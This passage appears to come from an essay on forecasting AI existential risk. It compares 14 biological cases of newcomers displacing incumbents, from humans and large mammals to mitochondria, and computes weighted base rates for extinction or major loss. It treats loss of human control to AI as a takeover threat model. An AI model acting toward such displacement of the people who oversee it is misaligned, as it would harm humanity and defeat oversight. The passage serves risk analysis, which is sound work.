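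*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the exercise more completely. It argues that a forecast based on past events is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced them and the one that will produce the new event. It says animal extinctions provide no information about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This is right about development but too strong about loss of control, because past cases can at least show that some supposed rules are false, including that a superior competitor always eliminates an inferior one.

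Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, find that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. These tools can therefore help an insurer with a million drivers more than a forecaster of AI risk, who has one case and no results yet.

### How similarity to AI changes the result

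The table compares the main cases. The last column rates the evidence that the newcomer caused the incumbent's loss.

| Newcomer and incumbent | Newcomer's advantage | Mechanism | Incumbent's outcome | Timescale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and large mammals | Tools, planning, coordination | Hunting, habitat change | 5% to 67% of larger species lost, depending on the region | Thousands of years | Strong, though climate contributed |
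| Brown tree snake and Guam's forest birds | Climbing at night, plenty of other prey | Predation | Nine of 13 species lost from Guam | About 40 years | Strong |
| Cats and ancient dogs | Unclear | Competition | Up to 40 species lost | Millions of years | Moderate |
| Grey and red squirrels | Digesting acorns, tolerating a virus | Competition, disease | Lost most of England and Wales | About 150 years | Strong |
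| C4 and C3 grasses | Photosynthesis suited to heat | Competition, helped by fire | Lost warm grasslands, kept cool ones | About 5 million years | Moderate |
| Cheilostome and cyclostome bryozoans | Overgrowing neighbours | Competition for space | Outnumbered, but no lasting decline | Tens of millions of years | Strong locally, weak worldwide |
| Cyanobacteria and anaerobes | Photosynthesis using water | Oxygen in air and sea | Lost the surface, kept the mud | Probably millions of years | Strong for lost territory, weak for extinction |
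| Introduced and native plants in New Zealand | Varied | Competition | Three of 2,065 species extinct | About 200 years | Good, but more losses may follow |
| Northern and southern mammals in South America | None demonstrated | Probably climate | About half of native genera lost | Millions of years | Weak |
| Bivalves and brachiopods | More energy for offspring | Mass extinction | Lost dominance | Sudden, with no full recovery | Weak |
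| Mammals and dinosaurs | None needed | Asteroid impact | Extinct except for birds | Sudden | Almost none |
| Trees and Late Devonian sea life | Deep roots | Nutrients, loss of oxygen | Many groups extinct | Millions of years | Weak |
| Burrowing animals and Ediacaran organisms | Burrowing | Disturbed sea floor, feeding | Almost all extinct | About 10 million years | Weak |
| Ancestor of mitochondria and its host | Use of oxygen | Merger | Survived as part of a new organism | Up to 500 million years | Strong for the merger |

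In three of the 14 cases, the newcomers (humans, the tree snake and the cats) probably helped to eliminate many incumbent species. In four more, the newcomers (grey squirrels, C4 grasses, cheilostomes and cyanobacteria) took over most of the incumbents' territory or came to outnumber them. Counting every case equally gives a base rate of 21% for extinction and 50% for any major loss, including extinction.

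A forecaster could instead give more weight to the cases that most resemble AI. If wᵢ is the weight of case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 otherwise, the weighted rate is Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ. The next table shows this rate when cases with a particular feature count ten times as much as the others.

| Feature given extra weight | Cases with the feature | Extinction of many species | Any major loss |
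|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21% | 50% |
| General intelligence | Humans | 52% | 70% |
| Rapid arrival | Humans, tree snake, grey squirrels, introduced plants | 42% | 68% |
| Dependence on the incumbent | Ancestor of mitochondria | 13% | 30% |

These percentages are not forecasts, because most of the cases are in the table for being famous and a factor of ten is arbitrary. AI has all three features, and the result rises or falls depending on which one a forecaster considers most important. In none of the cases did the incumbent design the newcomer and have a chance to test it beforehand, so no weighting of the table can account for that difference.

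Freitas-Groff's figures show the same sensitivity more simply. Suppose a forecaster uses only the human case, at 50%, and predators introduced to islands, at 0.58%. Giving the human case 1% of the weight yields an estimate of 1.1%. Giving it 10% yields 5.5%, about nine-tenths of which comes from the human case, and giving it half yields 25%. Adding more island predators would make the 0.58% more precise but would not show how much weight the human case deserves.
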